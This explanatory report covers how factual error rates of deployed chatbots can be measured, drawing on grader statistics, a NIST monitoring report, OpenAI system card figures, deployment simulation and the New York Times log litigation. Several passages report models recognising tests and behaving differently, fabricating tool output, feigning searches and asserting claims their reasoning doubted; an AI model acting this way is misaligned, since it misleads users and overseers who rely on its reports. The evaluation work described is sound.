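# How anyone can learn whether deployed AI systems give accurate answers: the audits, disclosures and records that exist

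## What it takes to know how often an AI system is wrong

Chatbots and AI writing assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these tools to look up medical advice, summarise the news and draft documents, including court filings and police reports. Some of the tools' statements are false, and some are entirely made up. Anyone relying on these tools needs to know whether this happens in one answer in ten or one in ten thousand, but the rate is rarely public.

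The deployed system that people use is a model together with its search function, tools and standing instructions. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, perhaps a hospital or a police department, puts it to use. An output is anything the system produces for the user, such as an answer, a summary or a draft report. Most outputs contain several claims, meaning single statements that can be true or false. "Error rate" can mean wrong claims divided by all claims, or outputs with at least one error divided by all outputs. For the same system, the second figure can easily be seven times the first.

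Anyone who wants to know the error rate of a deployed system needs four things:

1. A record of the outputs. Usually this is a conversation log, which stores what the user asked and what the system answered. If the deployer keeps only the version that a person edited afterwards, nobody can work out how often the machine's draft was wrong.
2. A representative sample, which means outputs that the checker draws at random from production traffic (the real conversations users have with the system). Complaints, viral screenshots and trick questions can all prove that errors happen. They don't give a rate.
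3. A reference to check the outputs against: a document, a recording, a database or an expert's judgment.
4. A route by which the result reaches someone who can act on it, by fixing the system, warning its users or withdrawing it.

Few people have all four. A journalist may have an excellent reference but no sample. A developer has the logs but, for most questions, no easy way to get a reference. Outside auditors differ widely in how much of the traffic they can see.

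### What counts as an error

Some errors are easier to catch than others. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, gives a simple example of a false claim, in which a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the model answers Charles Dickens. Anyone can catch that error by checking an encyclopedia.

A fabricated claim has no basis in any source. In the survey's example, a model says that the first person to travel to Mars was Sarah Collins, in 2022. No document says that Collins didn't go to Mars, so the checker has to show that no source supports the claim. This is trivial for a trip to Mars, manageable for a court case if a complete database of cases exists, and perhaps impossible for a quotation from an unpublished interview.

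An answer can also make claims that its cited source does not support. Alansari and Luqman describe an answer that correctly names Jane Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. The date may well be right, but if the answer cites that text, a reader who follows the citation will not find the date there. A checker who looks only at an encyclopedia will miss this problem.

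Checking each sentence for errors won't reveal a misleading omission. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-generated clinical notes often left out important details, including how long symptoms had lasted. A note might accurately report chest pain but omit that it had lasted three weeks. Only someone who was in the room or has the recording can tell that anything is missing.

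Researchers tend to call many of these errors "hallucinations", but they define the word differently, which makes published rates hard to compare. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with that word in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from answers in which the model admits doubt, and four said their own work did so. A system that often hedges its wrong answers can therefore have a high hallucination rate on one measure and a low rate on another.

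### How many outputs someone has to check

Suppose 3% of a system's claims are wrong and each answer contains eight claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all eight claims are right is $0.97^8$, or about 78%, so about 22% of answers contain at least one error. A company could still truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, because that figure is the share of claims that are right, not the share of answers without errors.

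Eight claims per answer is, if anything, a low estimate. *WildClaims* (2025), a dataset of factual claims from real ChatGPT conversations, contains 121,905 claims from 7,587 utterances, or about 16 per utterance. With 16 claims per answer and the same 3% error rate per claim, 39% of answers would contain at least one error.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports a test of three AI tools on questions about a set of documents. Twelve of the 40 responses contained a hallucination, and those responses tended to contain several, with averages of four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The sample is small, but such clustering would change the result a lot. At eight claims per answer and 3% wrong, 100 answers contain 24 wrong claims. If those come in threes, 8 answers contain an error, rather than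 the 22 expected if errors were independent. Converting an error rate per claim into a rate per answer therefore requires checking whole answers.

Detecting rare errors takes large samples. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a checker who reads $n$ random outputs has a $0.999^n$ chance of seeing no errors, so the checker must read about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Statisticians use the same calculation to get the rule of three: if $n$ random outputs contain no errors, the true error rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A hospital that finds no errors in 100 random AI-written notes can rule out an error rate above 3% with that confidence, but not a rate of 2%.

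Estimating a rate takes more outputs than spotting an error does. For 95% confidence the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the expected rate and $d$ the margin of error. To estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, $n$ comes to about 9,500. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. The total volume of traffic hardly matters: 9,500 random outputs serve about as well for a system with a billion conversations as for one with a million. But the result describes only the average output. Someone who wants the rate for medical questions, or for answers in Polish, needs roughly that many outputs again for each.

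### When a machine does the checking

At ten minutes per output, 9,500 checks take about 1,600 hours, and for medical or legal outputs those are an expert's hours. Large measurements therefore usually rely on a grader, most often a second language model that labels each output right or wrong. (OpenAI uses one on ChatGPT traffic.)

Graders make mistakes too, and when the true error rate is low, those mistakes can swamp the result. Take 10,000 outputs of which 2% are wrong, and a grader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs:

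| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The grader's reported error rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Of the 650 answers it flags as wrong, 490 (about three quarters) are correct. The grader also understates the developer's progress, because halving the true rate to 1% lowers the reported rate only to 5.75%.

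Epidemiologists ran into this problem with screening tests for disease, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. They write it for accuracy; for error rates it becomes

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.065 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

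which recovers the 2%. The flagged rate comes straight from the grader. The other two numbers can't, because to know what share of errors the grader catches, somebody has to know which outputs really are errors. That is why the correction needs a subsample that people check by hand and that the grader labels as well.

The corrected error rate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If human checks show a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate is 3.3%, and if they show 6%, it is 0.7%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 outputs that a person has checked and found correct.

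For rare errors, a grader used this way improves the estimate only if it very seldom flags a correct output. Suppose people check 2,000 random outputs and the grader labels an unlimited number of others. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate is 2% plus or minus about 1.3 points, while the 2,000 human checks alone give 2% plus or minus about 0.6 points. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce the corrected margin to about 0.5 points, slightly better than the human checks alone.

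Better statistics help somewhat, but they don't remove the need for human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the grader's two rates jointly, from a small set of human labels and a large set of machine labels. It also uses the human labels to rule out implausible values for the grader's rates. The basic method cuts the mean squared error of the estimate by up to roughly 9% against comparable methods. A version that treats the grader's more and less confident verdicts separately cuts it by up to roughly 30% against the strongest alternative tested. The gains are largest when human labels are scarce.

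Real graders can do worse than the one in the example. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model answer 160 cardiology questions and another check each claim against European guidelines. They then audited all 606 flags by hand, which most such studies don't do. The audit showed that only 284 flags, just under half, were true errors. The checking model was wrong in 235 cases, and the remaining 87 reflected differences between sources or between editions of the guidelines. A single run also caught only 36% to 41% of the true errors. When a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the machine's verdicts, the estimated share of missed errors was 3.2%, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The checker was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, so a stronger one might well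 do better.

A developer also cannot calibrate a grader once and reuse the result for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. A grader's score here is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. One grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Reusing one model's calibration for both can reverse the comparison. In Fiedler's data, doing so produced an estimate that favoured the weaker model with high confidence. A claim that a new model makes fewer errors than the last one therefore needs new human checks of the new model's outputs.

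### Why tests before release are not enough

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives three reasons why the tests developers run before release generally can't replace checks on real use. The tests cover too few of the ways people use a system. Testers pick questions because they are difficult or likely to cause failures, so the questions are not typical. And models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

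Their remedy is to take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. This solves much of the problem of untypical questions, but the forecasts were still generally off by a factor of up to two to five from the rates OpenAI measured after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for one type of misbehaviour, when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecasts covered things like prohibited content and deceiving users about tool use, not factual errors in general. The researchers attribute most of the largest misses to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

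The same study also found that the rates often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. This problem is harder to fix because developers keep editing a system's instructions after launch and users ask it different questions, so even a perfect forecast for launch day would become outdated.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and that controlled tests can't reproduce the variety of real use. They treat testing before release as valuable but incomplete.

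### What NIST heard about monitoring

Their document, which carries the number NIST AI 800-4 and came out in March 2026, draws on three workshops that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and on 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks by theme. The result is a catalogue of what practitioners and researchers find difficult. It does not measure how common each difficulty is, and it has no error rates for any system. It divides monitoring into six categories:

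- functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: is it transparent to the people using it, and are its outputs of high quality?
- security: can it withstand attacks and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote "human flourishing"?

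Accuracy is split between the functionality and human factors categories, so an organisation could report diligently on security, uptime and compliance and still not know how often its system gives wrong answers.

The most basic complaint was about methods. Attendees described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against" and did not know which commercial monitoring tools to trust. One asked whether anybody had assessed the tools. Others said it was often unclear what to measure. Standard measures are also hard to devise because what counts as a good output varies so much between uses.

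Rao and colleagues list a lack of "ground truth" (data with known correct answers) as a barrier to checking whether a system still works. One of the papers they reviewed describes this data as often late, costly or unavailable for live systems. The same shortage undermines graders, because a grader's error rates are unknown without human-checked examples.

Logs of AI use may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even with names removed, timestamps and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them. Aggregated statistics protect people better, but an outsider cannot use them to check an individual claim. Organisations also lack records of some AI use because employees use AI services through personal accounts and devices.

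User feedback is unlikely to get around these obstacles. One attendee expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Users who believe a false answer also have no reason to complain about it.

A developer also may not know how people use its model unless the deployer monitors that use and shares the findings, while deployers have little visibility into the model. Attendees saw few incentives to report incidents and noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary. They also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", but the document does not answer the question.

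Several public databases collect AI incidents, each by its own criteria. Attendees objected that these records depend on news coverage. That is a serious defect for measuring accuracy, because most wrong answers are not news and many are never noticed. The databases also can't provide an error rate, because they don't record how often people use AI. A database might hold 50 reports of invented court cases, but not the number of filings that people wrote with AI's help.

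Aviation, by contrast, systematically collects and investigates incident reports, which people can file anonymously. Turri (2026) presented this as a model in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a later NIST workshop. Turri suggested a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand accounts that investigators could follow up. This would greatly improve the record of known failures, but it would still miss errors that nobody notices, which only a random sample can find.

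More than 400 people attended NIST's May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST announced its report on the workshop that November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice that uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI. NIST still lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

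## OpenAI's own measurements on real ChatGPT conversations

Only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports error rates for prompts that the company called representative of real use. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model, the tests it ran and the risks it found.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5

OpenAI had each model answer the prompts with web browsing switched on, which is the default in ChatGPT. A grader with web access then picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked errors as minor or major. The results appear in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

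| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The model gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it answers and succeeded o3. The faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o.

Minor errors count toward the claim error rate but not the response error rate, which is why the two rates are almost the same for gpt-5-thinking even though its answers contain seven or eight claims each. The chart doesn't give the share of responses with an error of any size, but it allows a rough estimate. If the 7.2 correct claims in an average answer are 95.5% of its claims, the answer has about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 are wrong. So between 4.8% and 34% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained an error. For o3, the same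 calculation gives more than one wrong claim per answer.

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge extracted claims. They agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then reviewed the disagreements by hand, found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, and took this as a reason to trust it.

That may be right, but 75% is surprisingly low. At the error rates in the table, even a grader that passed every claim would agree with a perfect checker at least 87% of the time. Either the sample contained far more disputed claims than ordinary answers do, or the people and the grader differed a lot about what counts as an error. Correcting the results would also require knowing how often the grader catches errors and how often it flags correct claims, and a single agreement figure doesn't provide either rate. People judged only the claims the grader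 had extracted, so the check could not reveal claims the grader had missed.

The large gap between o3 (22.0%) and gpt-5-thinking (4.8%) is probably real despite these limitations, because a grader would have to treat the two models very differently to produce it alone. The absolute rates are less reliable than the gap between them.

The figures also describe new answers to prompts from existing traffic, not the answers that users later received. OpenAI measured sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in both kinds of answer. On fixed prompts that resembled real traffic, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. This is decent evidence that the fixed prompts represented real use fairly well. OpenAI published no matching live check for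 factual errors.

### Exam questions and the choice of denominator

The same card has results from three public question sets, and the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking varies widely among them. LongFact consists of requests for detailed answers about objects and concepts, and FActScore of requests for biographies of notable people. OpenAI graded both with o3, using one run to list the claims in an answer and further runs to check them in batches of ten by searching the web and marking each as true, false or unsure. On these sets gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. On the prompts from ChatGPT traffic, its rate of false claims was about a third of o3's. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, it got 40% wrong, only slightly better than o3's 46%.

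So a company could truthfully advertise a fivefold reduction even if a critic was also right that almost nothing had changed.

OpenAI ran SimpleQA without web access, so the 40% describes what the model produces from memory. That matters to businesses that build on the model without adding search, which OpenAI says many do. The figure is a poor guide to ChatGPT's accuracy, because there the model can look things up. Search could also introduce errors, for example if the model misreads a page or relies on an inaccurate one, and a test without search can't detect them.

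SimpleQA also shows how much a model's accuracy rate depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those the model answered, since a model can decline to answer. In the table below, the share of unanswered questions is 100% minus the shares answered right and wrong.

| SimpleQA, no web access | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 22% | 24% |
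| Wrong | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| Unanswered | 5% | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 42% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 89% | 33% | 99% |

Whether gpt-5-thinking-mini is more reliable than the larger gpt-5-thinking depends on the measure. It gives wrong answers to fewer of the questions it is asked (26% against 40%), but when it does answer, it is more likely to be wrong (54% against 42%). It declines to answer about two-thirds of the questions it can't get right, while gpt-5-thinking nearly always answers them anyway.

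A reader deciding whether to believe an answer needs the figure for attempted questions, while someone who wants a system that recognises the limits of its knowledge needs the bottom row. In this card, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly and, a few paragraphs earlier, for the share of claims that contain an error. A headline that gives only the phrase and a percentage could mean any of these measures.

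### New figures for the same model

In December 2025, OpenAI repeated the test on representative prompts in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. The card shows the rates in charts, and Aigazine, an AI news site, reported the figures in text. GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of its claims and a major error in 7.3% of its responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% four months earlier.

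Aigazine is a weak source for these numbers. But if they are right, the claim rate fell by three quarters while the response rate rose by half. A harder or easier batch of prompts would normally move both rates in the same direction, so the measurement method probably changed too.

The error rate could have fallen because the grader divided answers into smaller claims. In August, gpt-5-thinking's average answer had about 7.5 claims, 0.34 of them wrong. Splitting the same answer into 31 claims would give an error rate of 1.1% with the same number of errors. Leaving out minor errors would also lower the rate. OpenAI defined the August rate as the share of claims with "minor or major errors", and the December rate only as the share with a factual error.

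The rise in the response rate needs a different explanation, such as longer answers, harder prompts or a stricter standard for what counts as a major error. The model may also have changed, since OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest version of each older model. The settings may have changed too. OpenAI noted in its launch post for GPT-5.2 that it had set reasoning effort to the maximum available, which is not how most people use a chatbot. The two cards alone don't show which of these mattered.

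Readers therefore can't compare OpenAI's figures from different cards to see a trend. OpenAI gives the same warning about its tests for prohibited content, noting that graders, datasets and policies change over time. Comparisons within one card are much safer. In the December figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking was slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures, at 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses, and GPT-5.2 Thinking was better than either, at 0.8% and 5.8%.

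OpenAI described that result in two ways. In the card, it rated the new model as equal to the earlier ones or a little better. In the launch post, it said responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. Aigazine called the result one of the biggest improvements in accuracy in the GPT-5 line. A fall from 8.8% to 5.8% can fit any of these descriptions, because it is only 3 percentage points but about a third of the original rate.

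In the December card, OpenAI also broke the results down by subject, using a classifier to find prompts about business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five. The overall share of claims that were wrong was also below 1%, so the subject rates probably count claims rather than whole responses. If so, a lawyer who asks for a page of analysis containing 20 claims should expect an error more than 1% of the time.

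### From typical conversations to flagged ones

OpenAI tested its next releases differently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a new version of the company's fast model in March 2026. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* reports the results of two company tests. On subjects where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medicine, law and finance, hallucinations fell by 26.8% with web access and by 19.7% without it. On conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, they fell by 22.5% with web access and by 9.6% without it.

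GPT-5.4 followed two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section among its safety tests. In the launch post, OpenAI called the model its "most factual" yet, based on flagged conversations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI's result that GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

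From then on, OpenAI's standard was to measure flagged conversations. The only entry under hallucinations in the GPT-5.5 card is "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". For the fast version of that model, FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* relays OpenAI's report that inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on flagged conversations and by 52.5%, the figure used for the headline, on prompts about medicine, law and finance.

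OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes only the test on flagged conversations. The test measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones much less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures and reports substantial progress on both. This time OpenAI warns that it expects error rates on these conversations to be "much higher than the true error rates in production", so readers should not take them for the rates that users see.

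OpenAI published no rate of factual errors for typical use in its system cards from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. The newest such rate in its cards up to September 2026 is for GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Conversations that users have flagged for errors have two advantages over ordinary ones. Errors are common in them, so a few hundred can reveal a difference between two models that would take many thousands of ordinary conversations to detect. They are also easier to grade, because the user has already pointed to something wrong, and checking whether a model repeats a known mistake is easier than checking a whole answer from scratch.

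But the test set consists of older models' failures, which biases the comparison in favor of newer models. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but different ones. If both are tested on questions where users noticed the older model's errors, the older model will fail most of them and the newer one about 5%. The newer model will seem many times better, even though the two are equally accurate. Real models share many weaknesses, and OpenAI collects flags from users of several earlier models, so the actual bias must be smaller than in this example. It is hard to say how much smaller without knowing which models' errors make up the set.

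People also flag only the errors they notice, so the test will rarely include a wrong date in an answer about an obscure treaty.

The two GPT-5.4 figures give some idea of how hard the set is. False claims fell by 33% but responses with an error fell by only 18%, which happens when many responses contain several errors and removing one still leaves others. If errors were independent and both models' answers had equally many claims, these reductions would imply that about 79% of GPT-5.2's responses and about 65% of GPT-5.4's contained an error. Both percentages would be lower if errors clustered in certain responses. Either way, users can infer very little from the 18% figure about the answers they'll get to everyday questions.

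### Astra's changing hallucination rate

OpenAI did publish an absolute figure when it launched GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen to 4.2%, from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is not easy to interpret, and OpenAI published others that week.

In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post. In copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. on September 3, the rates were 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. In the copy from 5:20 p.m., when most people could open the page, they were 2% and 9.4%. Both were back at their original values by the following evening. The change made Astra's lead look bigger, with a rate 79% lower than Sol's instead of 66% lower.

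OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the individual run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, found this plausible and said such settings are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. Not all the changes favored OpenAI, since two Anthropic models' scores rose on a healthcare test.

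If a few points of noise are normal, though, a rate of 4.2% is imprecise, and its difference from 2% is within the noise. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Readers need at least that number to estimate the noise themselves.

It is also unclear what the 4.2% refers to. The only hallucination test in Astra's card uses flagged conversations, so the figure may well come from that set. Comparing it with the 4.5% that gpt-5-thinking scored on representative prompts in August 2025 would almost certainly understate the year's progress. OpenAI says flagged conversations are much harder, so 4.2% on them would be a far better result than 4.5% on ordinary ones.

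OpenAI states in a disclaimer on the launch post that the test scores are "the maximum at any effort". It also acknowledges that the product most people use may perform a little differently.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI didn't stop using representative prompts in 2026. It began using them to forecast other kinds of failure. The GPT-5.4 card contains a pilot of the method that Williams and colleagues later described in full as deployment simulation. It has five steps:

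1. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product. Only one reply is simulated per conversation, because adding more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had been tracking.
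4. The researchers fix a grader's instructions for each category and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

The fifth step sets this apart from an ordinary benchmark because the developer has to make a forecast that can turn out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI forecast in the GPT-5.4 card that about 47 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy, and Williams and colleagues later counted 63.

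The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories. Eleven concern prohibited or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. The forecast for invented tool output was one of the best. The simulation predicted 198 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, up from a measured 65 for GPT-5.2, and the actual rate was 207.

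Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. In the researchers' own test, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average.

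The simulation's main advantage is in predicting whether rates will rise or fall in real use. Among prohibited-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts chosen because an earlier model had failed on them, was right in 7 of 13 (54%), barely better than chance. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The samples are small and all come from one company's models, but the comparison bears directly on accuracy because the flagged conversations have the same selection flaw as the older test.

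Conversations from real traffic also look less like tests. When the researchers asked a model to classify conversations as real use or evaluations, it labeled about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 99% or more for standard test sets.

The simulation covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the model directly, the coding tool Codex and every conversation with an attached file. The sample therefore leaves out someone who uploads a contract and asks what it says, and a hospital whose own application runs on an OpenAI model.

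The method sometimes fails badly. The 21-fold miss on GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The researchers estimate that the largest miss would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

One of the 20 categories, "fabricated facts", is much narrower than its name suggests. The grader reads the model's private reasoning and counts a reply only if it presents something as true after the reasoning indicated that it wasn't. The category excludes a wrong date if the reasoning gave no sign that it was wrong, so it doesn't measure the overall error rate that users want.

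For GPT-5.2, the measured rate of replies in this category was 268 per 100,000, or 0.27%. Aigazine reads the December card as showing major factual errors in 5.8% of responses. The samples and graders differ, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that the vast majority of factual errors occur without any sign in the reasoning that the claim is false.

Even this narrow category was hard to forecast. The simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, less than half of GPT-5.2's measured rate, but the actual rate rose to 322. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast another increase and played it down, partly because the rate was very low and partly because a larger share of the cases its grader flags are false alarms in this category than in others. That caution is fair, but it applies equally to decreases.

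The fifth step is easy to skip, and OpenAI skipped it in the GPT-5.6 card. It had changed its pipeline so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly compare that card's forecasts with what happened after release. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

The method isn't limited to deception and prohibited content. OpenAI could regenerate replies to typical conversations, check them with the web-connected grader from the GPT-5 system card, publish a forecast of the factual error rate and compare it with the actual rate a month after launch. Browsing would be difficult to simulate because web pages change after the original conversation, and the simulation is already weakest at tool use. But OpenAI was already publishing factual error rates with browsing on in 2025, before it had the other parts of this method.

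### What outsiders can check

The case for letting developers measure their own models is that nobody else can do it as well. Williams and colleagues also tried their method on a public collection of older chats, and the forecasts were useful but clearly worse. Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning, which the graders for deception rely on. Even a skilled, well-funded independent laboratory could not have produced the table at the start of this section.

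OpenAI's researchers have also shown that a company can measure itself and report its failures honestly. They publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then filed a revised set after improving the pipeline but before looking at the outcomes. Later they found two mistakes in their analysis. Correcting the first made the older test look stronger, so that the simulation beat it in six of nine categories instead of eight. Correcting the second made the simulation look worse compared with assuming no change. They published both corrections, along with the result that failed to support their main hypothesis.

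Factual accuracy has had no comparable discipline. OpenAI picks the prompts, the grader, the settings and the denominator, and it has changed at least the prompts from one release to the next. This doesn't require bad faith, because a team that wants a sensitive test will move to harder prompts as its models improve. But a member of the public who asks how often ChatGPT is wrong learns only the percentage by which errors fell on a set of conversations that nobody outside OpenAI can see.

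Outsiders can't check the grading either, because the conversations are private. They can check whether the company measures the same thing each time and admits when it changes something. Chen wants it to become an industry norm for companies to explain what has changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does this in places. Astra's system card opens with a dated change log, and one entry records that the company corrected its scores on a health test on September 22 after finding a misconfiguration. But Forlini had to use the Internet Archive to piece together the history of the hallucination rate in the launch post.

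## How outsiders have obtained real chatbot conversations

Outsiders who want real conversations with a chatbot can get a court to order the company to produce them, or ask users to share their own. The New York Times and other publishers went to court against OpenAI, and their lawyers won access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

### The order to keep the logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had built their AI systems on millions of its articles without permission. Other news organisations have since joined the case. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word, and in May 2024 they asked for the conversation logs related to their content.

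OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused at first and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats instead. By May 13 OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would take any such steps voluntarily, and that day she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

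That duty ended on September 26, 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). That October, the company still held some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open. The order never covered ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI doesn't log those businesses' prompts or answers, so no court or auditor could later get them from OpenAI.

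### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million, the most OpenAI had offered. Both sides agreed they had to work from a sample, because OpenAI compresses old logs and would have to unpack billions of them to find every chat that mentions the Times.

In August 2025 the publishers gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations they had selected using metadata. OpenAI's post *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes them as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Both descriptions can be true if the publishers picked at random from the list.

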